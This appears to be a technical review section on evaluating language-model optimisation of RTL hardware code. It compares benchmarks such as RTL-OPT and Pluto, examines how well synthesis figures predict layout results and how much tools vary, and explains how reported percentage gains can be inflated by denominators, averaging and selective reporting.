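*CktEvo* (2026), a benchmark built from whole code repositories, also shows the effect of a stronger tool. The paper first optimised the designs with open-source tools, then repeated the experiment with Design Compiler's strongest mode, which could also move registers. The gains were smaller overall, but one audio design still became 10.6% faster and another design shrank by 537 µm², so the model had found some changes that the commercial tool had not.

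A strong synthesis tool also leaves large differences between versions of a circuit that have little in common. Susan and colleagues used Cadence's commercial tool Genus to synthesise several models' versions of the same circuits, with one library and one set of constraints. The results varied a lot between versions of the arithmetic circuits and little between versions of the control circuits. A test set with a lot of arithmetic is therefore likely to show larger gains than one made of control logic.

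### Scores on RTL-OPT

Lu and colleagues ran six models on the 36 circuits five times each. These are the averages:

| Model | Works correctly | Better than the weaker version | Better than the engineers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.8 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen | 21.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
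| Llama | 15.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

All six models are weak by current standards, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show that writing working code and improving it are separate abilities. GPT-4o-mini produced the most working circuits but improved only about half as many as DeepSeek R1, often because its version synthesised to the same result as the original. The scores were fairly stable across runs, with DeepSeek R1 improving 13 to 16 circuits in each.

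POET's results on the larger version of the benchmark came two months later and also used GPT-4o-mini. Ping and colleagues report that for 28 of 40 circuits, POET's final version beats the starting version on at least one measure and is no worse on any other. Ordinary prompting with the same number of attempts achieves this for 14, which is further evidence for POET's search method.

GPT-4o-mini's scores of 7.6 in the earlier test and 28 with POET can't be compared directly, because the earlier test used Design Compiler and one attempt per circuit, while POET used Yosys and many attempts. The starting code also differed. POET starts from the higher-power version of each circuit, which for some circuits seems to have been the one engineers had improved. Its starting areas for the saturating adder (78.47 µm²) and the 4-bit divider (40.96 µm²) exactly match the Yosys figures for the improved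 versions. Under Design Compiler, those versions use less power than the weaker ones, so the two tools seem to rank the versions differently by power.

### Other collections of small circuits

Four other benchmarks are similar enough to compare. One of them, PfP, dates from 2025. Ping and colleagues describe it as a set of small modules, each paired with a low-power version made by hand. The other three are larger and differ mainly in what they compare a model's circuit with:

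| Test set | Circuits | Compared with | Synthesis tool | Functional check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTL-OPT | 36, later 40 | a weaker and an improved human version | Design Compiler, Yosys | equivalence check, plus simulation for timing changes |
| Pluto | 114 | separate expert versions for area, delay and power | Yosys, Genus | testbench that allows different latencies |
| Timing-logic benchmark | 153 | Yosys' result for the unaltered code | Yosys | proof and simulation for the altered inputs |
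| Synthesis-in-the-loop study | 202 | a reference design | Yosys | testbench |

**Pluto** has the most useful reference designs, because an expert optimised each circuit three times, once for each measure. Compared with the unoptimised code, these versions reduced area by 19%, delay by 22% and power by 23% on average. To score a model's circuit on one measure, Abdelatty and colleagues calculate

e = max(0, T − x) / (T − R),

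where x is the circuit's value, R the best known value, and T a limit beyond which they consider a circuit inefficient. A broken circuit scores 0. If T is 120 µm² and R is 80 µm², a circuit with an area of 100 µm² scores 0.5.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of T. If the unoptimised original in this example also has an area of 100 µm², a model that returns it unchanged scores 0.5. On Pluto, GPT-4o-mini's working rewrites averaged about 0.93 out of 1 for area (its area score of 0.469 divided by its success rate of 0.506). On RTL-OPT, the same model improved only 28% of the circuits it got right. Pluto's circuits may be easier, but its scoring may also give high marks to circuits that barely change.

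Pluto also provides evidence against a strong effect of tool choice. It synthesised all the reference designs with both Yosys and Genus, using different cell libraries, and found consistent scores. One likely reason is that the experts synthesised each version to confirm it was better before including it. So gains can carry over between tools when the edits are carefully selected. Pluto concludes from a second experiment that coding style matters more than synthesis settings, but that experiment covers only three circuits and only Yosys.

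Pluto's functional checks are weaker than its description suggests. Pluto describes its testbenches as covering the full range of inputs, but the one it prints, for a circuit that counts the zeros at the end of a 32-bit number, tests only zero and 200 random numbers. Only one 32-bit number in 65,536 ends in 16 or more zeros. A circuit that gave the wrong answer for all such numbers except zero would pass this kind of test about 99.7% of the time.

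The printed original and expert versions of a processor's arithmetic unit differ in a way that random tests would be very unlikely to find. The original stores its result in 33 bits and sets the `zero` output only if all 33 are 0. The expert's smaller version checks only the lower 32. If the circuit adds 1 and 2³² − 1 as unsigned numbers, the lower 32 bits are all 0 and the 33rd is 1, so the expert's version sets `zero` and the original does not. The expert's version fits the written description better, but it is not equivalent to the original.

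**The timing-logic benchmark** from *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2025) has 54 logic circuits, 27 data paths, 40 state machines and 32 circuits with multiple clocks. The researchers made each circuit more complicated in ways meant to preserve its function, then tested whether an optimiser could undo the changes.

RTLRewriter and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) reduced the logic circuits to their original size, while Yosys produced 3.25 times as many cells. For the state machines, GPT-4's circuits were 7.9 times as large as the baseline. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models simplify logic well but reason poorly about timing.

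Some of the timing tests may penalise optimisers for being careful. In one example, the researchers add three empty states to a traffic-light controller between green and yellow. A state normally lasts at least one clock cycle, so if the timer doesn't run shorter to compensate, removing the states makes the lights change earlier. If it does, the optimiser has to understand the timer before removing them. In the tests with multiple clocks, the added logic includes synchronisers, which pass data safely between parts of a chip that run on different clocks. The clocks in these tests match, but an optimiser that can't confirm this should leave the synchronisers in place.

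**The synthesis-in-the-loop study** is Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*. They gave 32 models 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM, two older benchmarks for writing circuits from descriptions, with five attempts at each. A working circuit scores 100 / cost, up to a maximum of 100, where

cost = 0.5 × (area / reference area) + 0.5 × (delay / reference delay) + 0.1 × (extra synthesis warnings).

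A circuit that is 50% larger than the reference and equally fast has a cost of 1.25 and scores 80. One that is 20% smaller has a cost of 0.9 and would score 111, but the cap reduces this to 100. The score therefore detects inefficient circuits but does not measure improvements on the reference. One extra warning raises the cost by as much as a 20% increase in area.

Gemini 3 Pro came first with 85.1, counting the best of its five attempts at each task. The area and delay rankings barely changed when Fu and colleagues repeated the synthesis with two other cell libraries, so the choice of library matters little for comparing models. They didn't test whether the choice of synthesis tool matters, because they used Yosys each time.

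### Deliberately poor starting code

The least realistic test circuits contain waste that nobody would write, such as the addition of 0 and the multiplication by 1 in the RTLRewriter example discussed earlier. A good synthesis tool removes this kind of waste, so a re-test with one exposes the problem. Other inefficient code is harder for a tool to fix. The starting code for Pluto's zero-counting circuit works roughly like this:

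```
low = din & (~din + 1);        // keeps only the lowest 1 in din
for (i = 0; i < 32; i = i + 1)
  idx = idx + (low[i] ? i : 0);
```

The loop describes 32 additions, but `low` never has more than one bit set, so at most one of the added numbers is nonzero. To remove the adders, a synthesis tool would have to detect this property of `low`. A person who knows it can replace each addition with an OR, which needs no carries. The expert's versions of this circuit have 33% less area, 44% less delay or 34% less power, depending on which one the expert optimised for.

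These savings are real in that the tool would probably not have made them itself, but they depend on the original code using a chain of 32 adders to find the position of one bit. A chip company's engineers would be unlikely to leave such code in a block whose size mattered, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would save there.

Pluto's results by source also suggest that the choice of starting code affects the average. The experts reduced area by 10.5% for problems from VerilogEval and by 18.8% for those from RTLLM. The average for the whole set is 19.2%, so the remaining problems must have had larger savings on average. Those problems come from sources such as RTLRewriter's collection and ChipDev, a website for practising Verilog.

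The same figures show that RTLLM's reference code, which many papers treat as a human standard, is not optimised. Zhou and colleagues measured TTT-RTL's median cut of 47% in the PPA product against this code. Pluto's experts cut RTLLM's area by 18.8%, its delay by 22.8% and its power by 20.4%, but in separate versions. A single version with all three savings would cut the product by about 50%, though an expert's version would normally achieve less. TTT-RTL's median may therefore beat a careful human's result, but by much less than 47%.

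### Circuits that models may have seen in training

A language model may also do well on a test circuit because the circuit and its solution were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the weaknesses of earlier RTL benchmarks, along with small numbers of mostly trivial designs and weak functional checks.

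Many test circuits have been public for years. *TuRTLe* (2025) reports that the 156 problems in VerilogEval come from HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises, and corrects six of the reference solutions, which had synthesis problems. Optimisation tests are at greater risk when each circuit is published with its improved version, because the improved version is the answer. RTLRewriter's pairs have been public since 2024 and RTL-OPT's since January 2026, so any model trained on more recent data may have seen both versions.

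Abdelatty and colleagues say their manual work guarantees that models had not seen any part of Pluto. This guarantee can hold for the new testbenches and expert versions if a model was trained before the benchmark came out, but not for the problems they took from public sources.

It is hard to tell how much contamination raises the scores. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solve nearly 88% of VerilogEval at the first attempt. On the paper's own benchmark, the best model succeeds only about 23% of the time when it must describe a circuit in words and then rebuild it from the description.

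The new task is harder and many of its circuits are longer, so that gap doesn't measure memorisation. The new circuits are also public. Of the 10,028 designs, 9,057 come from published collections that language models generated for training other models, and the rest come from public code repositories. The low score suggests that seeing a circuit in training is not enough for a model to reproduce it. Famous exercises with many published solutions may be easier to memorise.

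Testing a system on circuits it has already learned from can also contaminate the results. *ARES* keeps successful optimisations in a long-term memory, so its researchers filled this memory using 21 of their 24 circuits and kept the other three out of it. AutoPPA learned its rules from public code, so a fair test needs circuits that were not in that code.

One way to test for memorisation is to change a known circuit's code without changing what the circuit does. A model that relies on remembering the published code should do worse on the changed version. Xu and colleagues altered circuits to test something else, but their results can also be used for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did equally well on the original and altered logic circuits, which counts against simple recall. The area of GPT-4's state machines rose from 1.8 to 7.9 times the baseline after the changes, but the altered circuits were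 also harder, so memorisation is only one possible explanation.

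## How far do synthesis figures predict the finished chip?

Most of the savings reported so far are calculated from figures taken right after synthesis, before layout. At that stage, delay and power are partly estimates, and layout can change the area as well.

### What synthesis leaves out

A longer wire takes longer to charge, and a synthesis tool must estimate each wire's length. *LevelSyn* (2026) predicts where the gates will sit while the tool is still choosing library cells. Two versions of it cut delay by 22% and 27% on average, which suggests that better estimates can lead to faster circuits. RTL edits also affect wire length. Resource sharing, for example, may bring signals from opposite ends of a block to a single multiplier. The synthesis report shows the saved multiplier but may miss most of the delay added by the longer wires.

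Congestion occurs where more wires need to cross a region than it has room for. The routing software then sends some of them on detours or moves them to other metal layers, which changes their delay. As *CLDRoute* (2026) points out, one placement can lead to several routings, so the result isn't settled even when every gate has its final position.

Synthesis also assumes that the clock reaches all registers at the same moment, though the engineer usually adds a safety margin. The real clock tree takes up area, switches in every cycle and delivers the signal slightly earlier to some registers than to others. Layout software also resizes gates and inserts more buffers to repair timing, so the final netlist differs from the one synthesis produced.

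Switching activity is a different kind of unknown, because layout doesn't reveal it either. It depends on the work the chip does.

### Comparing the estimates with the layout

Jeong and Kahng (2010), in *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation*, tested whether a better netlist gives a better layout. They synthesised one encryption circuit eight times, with clock periods from 1.6 to 2.4 ns, and then laid out all eight netlists for a 2 ns clock. After synthesis, the worst slack at 2 ns ranged from +0.400 ns for the best netlist to −0.395 ns for the worst. After layout and a final timing check, it ranged from −0.081 to −0.449 ns, and the netlist that had been worst after synthesis was now the best. The rank correlation between slack after synthesis and slack after layout is about −0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

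This result comes from one circuit in an old 65 nm process, and all eight netlists came from the same RTL. The netlists probably differed largely in gate sizes and local logic, which layout software can change again. Layout software can't remove a redundant multiplier, so the result is better evidence about small timing differences than about large structural ones.

Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, looked at the later stages. They took ten circuits of 33,000 to 427,000 cells and made 20 layouts of each, changing only the settings that control where the software puts large ready-made blocks such as memories. They then compared the WNS at each stage with the final value:

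| Stage of the estimate | Average rank correlation with final WNS | Average time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clock tree | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| After the clock tree | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| After global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| After detailed routing | 1 (the final value) | 3.7 hours |

Global routing plans roughly which regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing draws the exact wires. The 20 layouts of a circuit have identical synthesis figures because they share a netlist, so synthesis can't predict any of the differences between them. The experiment doesn't test whether synthesis ranks different RTL versions correctly. But it suggests a quick way to check them, since stopping after global routing takes about a twentieth of the time and mostly preserves the ranking by timing.

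### How much results vary by chance

Design tools rely on rules of thumb because the problems they solve are too large for an exact answer, and a trivial change to the input can lead to a different result. Chan, Kahng and Woo (2020), in *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction*, measured this in commercial tools with a 14 nm process. They shuffled the lines of a netlist 100 times, which doesn't change the circuit. Total wire length varied by up to 7% in one layout tool and 2.5% in another. Renaming the gates had no effect in the first tool but changed the result by up to 2.5% in the second.

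They also fed the netlist from a finished layout back into the same tool. The tools used 4% and 10% more wire the second time, even though the first layout had already achieved the shorter length.

Synthesis varies too. Chan and colleagues synthesised four circuits at seven clock periods, each within 3 picoseconds of the intended one. The spread below is the largest area minus the smallest, as a percentage of the area at the intended clock:

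| Circuit | Cells | Area spread, first synthesis tool | Area spread, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuit | 15,000 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Image compressor | 60,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| SweRV processor | 110,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| BlackParrot processor | 314,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The processors' total area varies far less, but it includes 28 and 49 memory blocks, whose area synthesis can't change. Based on the area per cell in the encryption circuit, these blocks probably make up most of the total, so the area of the logic alone varies several times as much as the totals in the table.

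Timing after layout is even less stable. In five runs with identical settings, one layout tool gave the image compressor a WNS between −0.036 and −0.061 ns, with a 0.4 ns clock. In the other tool, changing BlackParrot's clock period by up to 3 picoseconds moved its total negative slack between −7.9 and −50.9 ns. All four circuits miss their clock targets, and Jeong and Kahng found that circuits under more timing pressure tend to react more strongly to small changes. Whether a layout succeeds can also depend on the random seed. Some averages in *See it to Place it* (2026) cover two seeds instead of three because OpenROAD couldn't route the third layout.

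### Setting a 2% gain against the variation

Suppose a language model rewrites the encryption circuit and the first synthesis tool reports 2% less area. The seven areas behind that tool's 4.1% spread have a standard deviation of 1.5% of their mean. If the rewritten circuit varies as much, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of

1.5% × √2 = 2.1%.

If the variation is roughly normal, comparing one run of each version would show a saving of 2% or more about one time in six, even if the rewrite had no real effect. Averaging five runs of each version at slightly different clock periods reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.5% × √(2/5) = 0.95%, and the chance of a false saving that large to about one in fifty.

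The problem is bigger for a search, because it keeps the smallest of many results. If a search tries 20 rewrites that change only names and the order of statements, each result is in effect a random draw from the same distribution. The smallest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, which is 2.8% here, so the search would typically show a saving of about that size without having improved anything. Synthesising the original and the winner several more times after the search corrects for this, because those runs played no part in choosing the winner.

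Averaging over many circuits also reduces the noise. Ouyang and colleagues report an average area saving of 1.2% over 16 designs. If each comparison had a standard deviation of 2.1%, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.5%, so the 1.2% saving could well be real, though a saving of that size on a single design could easily be noise. Their average power saving of 13% is far larger than this kind of variation.

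Repeated runs are already normal in some layout research. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports post-routing results for nine runs of one placement method (three for each of three seeds) and for another method with ten seeds.

### What changed in the audit's layout runs

Hou and Pan, whose audit of evaluators showed how often a cell count favours a broken circuit, also carried out 26 layout runs with OpenROAD and Nangate45, an open 45 nm library. They used two pairs of circuits. One pair consists of a multiplier that finishes in one cycle and an iterative one that takes 16. The other has a checksum unit that finishes in one cycle and a serial one that takes 32. They laid out each pair at three clock targets:

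| Pair | Clock period (ns) | Area of the slower-to-finish version, relative to the one-cycle version | Which versions meet the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.69 | 0.85 | both |
| Multiplier | 1.35 | 0.78 | both |
| Multiplier | 1.22 | 0.67 | iterative only |
| Checksum | 0.55 | 2.12 | both |
| Checksum | 0.475 | 2.02 | both |
| Checksum | 0.45 | 2.00 | serial only |

The area saving of the iterative multiplier grows from 15% to 33% as the clock period shrinks by 28%, although the RTL of both versions stays the same. This is probably because the one-cycle multiplier needs larger and larger gates to meet the timing target. At the tightest clock it is still too slow, while the iterative version works, so the 33% saving is measured against a circuit that misses the target. The serial checksum unit is twice as large as the parallel one at every target, probably because it has to store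 its data and count its steps.

Hou and Pan also repeated two of the layouts at the middle clock target, using five random seeds. The one-cycle multiplier's area varied by 0.3% and its delay by 0.6%. The one-cycle checksum unit's area varied by 1.1% and its delay by 1.0%. These variations are modest, perhaps because both circuits are small and meet their clock targets. The runs used one tool and one library, so they don't measure how much the results would differ with another tool.

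For these runs, Hou and Pan had no suitable file for checking that the drawn circuit matched the netlist, though all the layouts they kept passed the geometric rules. They also made the runs before fixing their study plan, and they treat them as a feasibility test.

### Power figures without real activity

A synthesis tool can report power without information about the chip's workload by assuming how often each input changes. *PipeRTL* (2026), for instance, reports switching power under Design Compiler's default activity model. *GENIAL* (2025) describes the more careful practice of simulating the synthesised netlist and counting how often each wire changes from one cycle to the next. The accuracy of that count still depends on how well the simulation's inputs represent the chip's workload.

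The assumption matters most for edits that save power by stopping idle logic. The operand-isolation rewrite described earlier, for example, feeds zeros to a multiplier when its result isn't used. If the tool assumes that the circuit uses the multiplier half the time, the rewrite seems to remove up to half of the multiplier's switching. If the real program uses the multiplier in 95% of cycles, the rewrite removes about 5%, and the added gates may use more power than this saves.

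Hou and Pan checked for bad activity data by calculating each checksum unit's switching power while working and while idle. They required the working power to be clearly higher. The parallel unit's calculated power was 35.4 times as high when working as when idle, but the serial unit's was lower when working, at 0.845 times its idle power. The tool still produced a normal-looking energy figure for the serial unit, but Hou and Pan rejected it and declared the energy comparison inconclusive.

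The reported energy for the parallel unit is 3.93 picojoules per operation, with a spread of 1.8% over the five seeds. The multipliers' energy figures were also left out of any ranking, because the validity rule for them hadn't been settled in advance. Even the accepted figure should be treated with some caution, since the simulation may have supplied direct activity data for only a small share of the wires.

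### What carries over from a 45 nm library

Many results in this field use open 45 nm libraries because anyone can download them and repeat the work. *EDALearn* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes circuits at 45 and 32 nm as simpler to lay out than those at 7 nm, where trade-offs between power, speed and area become harder. The 7 nm library it uses, ASAP7, is also a research model, not a process that a factory runs.

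Absolute figures don't carry over from one cell library to another. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (Jiang, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio of cell areas between NanGate45 and ASAP7 at roughly 16, so a block that takes 160 µm² in NanGate45 would take about 10 µm² in ASAP7. It also warns that papers may use different libraries, operating conditions or routing rules for what looks like the same test circuit. *DeepCircuitX* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained to predict PPA with one library can't predict it for another.

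Percentage savings should carry over between technologies better than absolute figures, but they can still change with the synthesis settings. Hou and Pan used the same settings for both multipliers, and the saving more than doubled when they changed the clock. *TuRTLe* therefore claims too much when it argues that applying the same settings to the human's circuit and the language model's makes its comparisons independent of the technology.

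A cell library can have the same effect, because it sets the relative areas of the gates. In the five-cell library from the counter example, an XOR built from NANDs takes up 16 units of area. A rewrite that replaces it with three NANDs (12 units) would reduce that area by a quarter. In a library with a ready-made XOR cell of 8 units, the same rewrite would increase the area by half.

The evidence for transfer is nevertheless fairly encouraging. *ChipSeek* (2025) describes a model trained with feedback from design tools to write efficient Verilog. The model's gains on a combined measure of energy, delay and area held up across three open libraries, two synthesis tools and two optimisation targets. However, the three libraries are for 130 to 180 nm processes, which are much older than those used for current processors. *PRISM* reports consistent gains in area, power and delay across three technology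 nodes, but these were also measured after synthesis.

A saving that comes from removing an operation or a register should carry over to another process, because unnecessary logic takes up area and uses power in any cell library. Timing gains are less certain to carry over. Newer processes have faster gates, but their thinner wires have more resistance, so wires account for a larger share of the delay, and a 45 nm synthesis run provides little information about that share. Power savings may also change, since the balance between switching and leakage differs between processes.

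### When synthesis figures are enough

There are good reasons to stop at synthesis during a search. The complete flow can take weeks on a large chip, according to *See it to Place it*, so running every candidate through it would be infeasible. Stopping at synthesis also avoids choices about the chip's outline and the position of its blocks, which would add variation. According to *Mind the Delta*, industrial teams judge RTL variants by the synthesised netlist because that is what the layout team receives.

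Synthesis figures are good enough for ranking versions of a circuit when the difference between them is several times the variation for that circuit and comes from removing logic that layout can't put back. *RTLScout* reports area and delay reductions of 10% to 40% for its four circuit blocks, and most of these are large enough, at least for deciding which versions to take through layout. The figures are less reliable for slack on a circuit that barely meets its clock target, for edits that lengthen wires, and for power estimates based on default switching activity.

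Variants of large designs are harder to rank. *Mind the Delta* describes 330 variants that coding agents wrote for 43 designs. The median area difference between a variant and its original was 12.4% for designs of up to 15,000 cells, but only about 2% for those above 346,000. To estimate the noise, its selection method synthesises the original again with the clock period 1% shorter and 1% longer. It then stops a variant's run early only if the predicted area is worse than the best finished one by more than the larger of the two resulting changes. This estimate needs only two extra synthesis runs, and most optimisation papers could report it.

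Small circuits can be laid out quickly enough to check at least some versions. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* sets agents PPA targets in self-contained OpenROAD projects. A team could rank hundreds of versions by synthesis, then run the original and the best few through global routing with several seeds each. By Chen and Han's timings, five seeds for each of four versions would take about four hours on one machine.

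## How is a percentage gain calculated, and what can inflate it?

Two groups can report different gains from the same measurements, depending on what they divide by, how they average over circuits and which results they include.

### The denominator

If a rewrite shrinks a circuit from 100 to 80 µm², the reduction is (100 − 80) / 100 = 20%. Dividing by the new value gives (100 − 80) / 80 = 25%. The summary of the RTL-OPT benchmark by Lu and colleagues divides by the new value. These are its averages over 36 circuits:

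| Measure | Weaker version | Improved version | Printed improvement | Reduction from the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, Yosys (µm²) | 559.7 | 503.1 | 11.25% | 10.1% |
| Area, Design Compiler (µm²) | 1,337.4 | 1,047.7 | 27.64% | 21.7% |
| Cells, Design Compiler | 1,226.8 | 901.8 | 36.04% | 26.5% |
| Power, Design Compiler (mW) | 14.0 | 9.1 | 53.37% | 35% |

A printed percentage g of this kind corresponds to a reduction of g / (1 + g), so the exaggeration grows with the gain. At a printed gain of 53.37%, the improved circuits still use about two thirds of the original power, though a reader could think that power had more than halved. Halving the power would be printed as a gain of 100%.

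Cutting the delay by 20% allows a 25% higher clock frequency, so either figure can correctly describe the same speed gain. A paper therefore has to state whether its percentage refers to delay or clock frequency.

A percentage gain also depends on the starting circuit. *Meta-RTL* reports a 7.8% timing improvement over circuits that Dr. RTL had already optimised, so this figure can't be compared with another system's gain over unoptimised code.

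### Percentages of slack

For worst negative slack (WNS), Ouyang and colleagues calculate the improvement as

100 × (x − x₀) / |x₀|,

where x₀ is the slack before and x the slack after. The address calculator in RTL-OPT shows the problem with this common formula. With a 1 ns clock, the engineers' edit improves its WNS from −0.03 to −0.01 ns, which is a gain of 67%. The slowest path went from 1.03 to 1.01 ns, so it became 2% shorter. With a 0.1 ns clock and a weaker synthesis setting, the WNS goes from −0.62 to −0.60 ns. This is the same 0.02 ns, but now the formula gives 3%.

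Suppose the slowest path takes D₀ before the edit and the clock period is T. For a path that misses its clock, the formula multiplies the true percentage change in the path by

D₀ / (D₀ − T).

The factor is 34 for the address calculator at 1 ns and 1.2 at 0.1 ns. If the path exactly meets the clock, the slack is zero and the formula divides by zero. When the slack is just above zero, a tiny improvement produces a large percentage, so going from +0.01 to +0.03 ns counts as a 200% gain.

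In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, D₀ was about 1.4 T, so the factor is 3.5. This is why their average WNS gain was 103% when the path was only about 30% shorter. One controller also raises the average. Its WNS went from −8.9 to +18 ns, a gain of about 302%, while the other 15 designs average 90%. Reporting the path delay and the clock period in nanoseconds would avoid both problems.

### Combined scores

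Multiplying area, power and delay into a single score makes savings look larger, as with TTT-RTL's 65% cut. *ARES* reports that this product fell to an average of 0.731 times its original value on a small encryption controller, which is equivalent to saving about 10% on each measure.

The same paper also reports how much of a gap its system closed. A language model wrote an arithmetic unit with a product of 174.8, and a published version optimised by hand had 36.9. Over six runs, the system brought the draft down to 49.3 on average, which closes

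(174.8 − 49.3) / (174.8 − 36.9) = 91%

of the gap. The result is still 34% above the hand-optimised circuit. A worse first draft would have made the percentage higher for the same final circuit. The target matters too, since the system could also improve the hand-optimised version, to 23.6. Measured against that, it closed 83% of the gap.

### Averages over many circuits

An average can describe a whole benchmark or mostly one circuit in it. The per-circuit tables in RTL-OPT's appendix give these area savings for the engineers' edits:

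| Method | Strongest mode, 1 ns | Ordinary mode, 0.1 ns |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all areas, then compare the totals | 31% | 22% |
| The same, without the 16-bit and 32-bit dividers | 7% | 17% |
| Mean of the 36 percentages | 16% | 23% |
| Geometric mean | 19% | 25% |
| Median | 8% | 19% |

(For one adder, the 1 ns table prints the power in place of the improved area. The calculation uses 350.06 µm² instead, the area of a model's rewrite with the same power and number of cells.)

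At 1 ns, the two dividers account for 9,461 of the 10,677 µm² saved, or 89%. They are among the three largest circuits, and both shrink by more than half. Excluding them understates the saving, because a register block that barely changes makes up half of the remaining area. The published improvements come from the 0.1 ns setting, where the dividers account for 62% of the area saving and 86% of the power saving. Without them, total power falls by 15% instead of 35%.

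Comparing totals is useful in practice only if a chip contains one copy of each circuit. The mean of the percentages gives every circuit equal weight, so a 10-cell comparator counts as much as a 14,000-cell divider. It also weights increases more heavily than decreases. If one circuit halves in size and another doubles, the mean is a 25% increase.

The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios of new to old value and takes the nth root. Halving and doubling cancel out, which makes it the better choice for ratios. It doesn't work for slack, which may be zero or negative, and a single very small ratio can change it a lot. In RTL-OPT, one encoder shrinks by 74%. The encoder's area, power and cell count are identical in the tables for the two clock periods, even though the periods differ tenfold, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Without that circuit, the geometric mean gain at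 1 ns drops from 19% to 16%.

Totals can also understate a gain. In *Meta-RTL*'s comparison with Dr. RTL on 20 designs, a processor that hardly changed accounts for a quarter of the summed WNS. The total improves by 7.8%, but the mean of the per-design percentages is about 13%. On ten further designs, the total improves by 20.5%, but one design supplies 77% of that improvement. Without that design, the improvement is 7%. The paper reports how much this design contributes.

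### Choosing which results to report

An "up to" figure describes only the best circuit in a set. In *PRISM*, the mean area saving over 39 small circuits is 23.6% and the median is 18%, but the same results would also support a claim of "up to 96%". The 96% comes from a fixed-point subtractor that shrank from 417 to 17 µm². The original was larger than the benchmark's 64-bit subtractor, yet the optimised version is smaller than *PRISM*'s optimised 8-bit adder. A fixed-point adder shrank by 93%. *PRISM* checked these two circuits only with a testbench, so their savings are at least as likely to come from missing functions as from exceptional rewrites. Together they add four percentage points to the mean. AMD's "up to 14%", which a later section covers, is also a maximum.

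Picking the best of several runs has a similar effect, on top of the random variation in the synthesis tools. *ARES* gives the results of six runs on the arithmetic unit, all starting from a product of 174.8. With the model's reasoning effort fixed at medium, the final products ranged from 65.1 to 135.4, a reduction of 23% to 63%. When the system could raise the effort after progress stalled, the average reduction was 72%, the best 87% and the worst 37%. An engineer can run the system six times and keep the best circuit, but the cost is then that of all six runs.

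Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on RTL-OPT. Llama improved 5 circuits in its best run and 2.8 on average, while DeepSeek R1 improved 16 in its best run and 14.8 on average. Reporting only the best run would therefore have inflated the result more for Llama, the weaker model.

Testing a winner on new circuits can show how much of its lead came from selection. For *Meta-RTL*, a language model independently wrote 16 search programs, which the researchers scored by a weighted sum of timing and area gains. The best scored 0.181 on the 20 designs used to pick the winner, against an average of 0.138. On ten new designs, it scored 0.105. The new designs seem harder, since Dr. RTL's score also fell, but that score fell by 26% and the winner's by 42%. The program that *Meta-RTL* developed over eight rounds was also the best of 16, yet it scored 0.263 on the old designs and 0.266 on the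 new ones. Its lead therefore looks real, although the researchers say repeated trials are still needed.

Leaving out failures raises an average as well. These are the mean power savings on RTL-OPT from the per-circuit results of Ping and colleagues:

| Method | Working circuits, of 40 | Power saving, working circuits only | Power saving, all 40 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 29 | 12% | 9% |
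| REvolution | 36 | 26% | 24% |
| POET | 40 | 35% | 35% |

In the last column, a failure counts as a saving of zero, because an engineer would keep the original circuit in that case. Failures were concentrated in complex arithmetic and in circuits with registers, so they are not a random sample.

Finally, a paper can report only one measure. POET cut the power of a circuit called `gray` by 73%, from 384 to 102 µW, the best result of any method. But the circuit's area grew from 99 to 261 µm² and its delay from 0.32 to 0.86 ns, so the product of power, area and delay nearly doubled.

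RTL-OPT's summary lists the 27.64% and 53.37% improvements alongside an average worst negative slack (WNS) of 0.0 for both the weaker and the improved versions. The per-circuit WNS figures for that setting instead average −0.86 ns for the weaker versions and −0.91 ns for the improved ones, and 20 of the 36 circuits became slower. For example, the improved 32-bit divider uses 40% less power and 19% less area, but its slowest path is 11% longer.

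### Equal budgets

A system that makes more attempts will usually find a better circuit, so a fair comparison has to give each system the same budget. In *COEVO*'s comparison, the methods used between 900 tokens per circuit (a single prompt) and 174,800 (EvolVE, an evolutionary search). *COEVO* used 143,100 and gave the two other evolutionary systems the same model, population size and number of generations, which is reasonably fair. VeriAgent, a multi-agent system, ran in its original configuration and used 17,000 tokens. It had no outright wins on the 49 circuits and lost on 46, but this may be because it used only about an eighth as many tokens as *COEVO*.

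Equal token counts can still hide unequal costs, because providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. Counting calls is worse, since a call with more reasoning costs more. *ARES* therefore multiplies each type of token by its price and adds up the dollars. It then divides by the average cost of one high-effort call on the same design, so that a general price change doesn't affect the comparison. Three systems each ran three times on the encryption controller, with 25 new versions per run:

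| System | Average product, relative to the original | Cost, in high-effort calls |
|---|---|---|
| REvolution | 0.977 | 9 |
| *ARES* | 0.731 | 18 |
| Dr. RTL | 0.771 | about 50 |

All three systems made the same number of versions, but Dr. RTL cost more than five times as much as REvolution. *ARES* beat Dr. RTL at about a third of the cost, which is a strong result, though Dr. RTL isn't designed to reduce power and the product includes power. The win over REvolution is less conclusive because REvolution cost only half as much as *ARES*.

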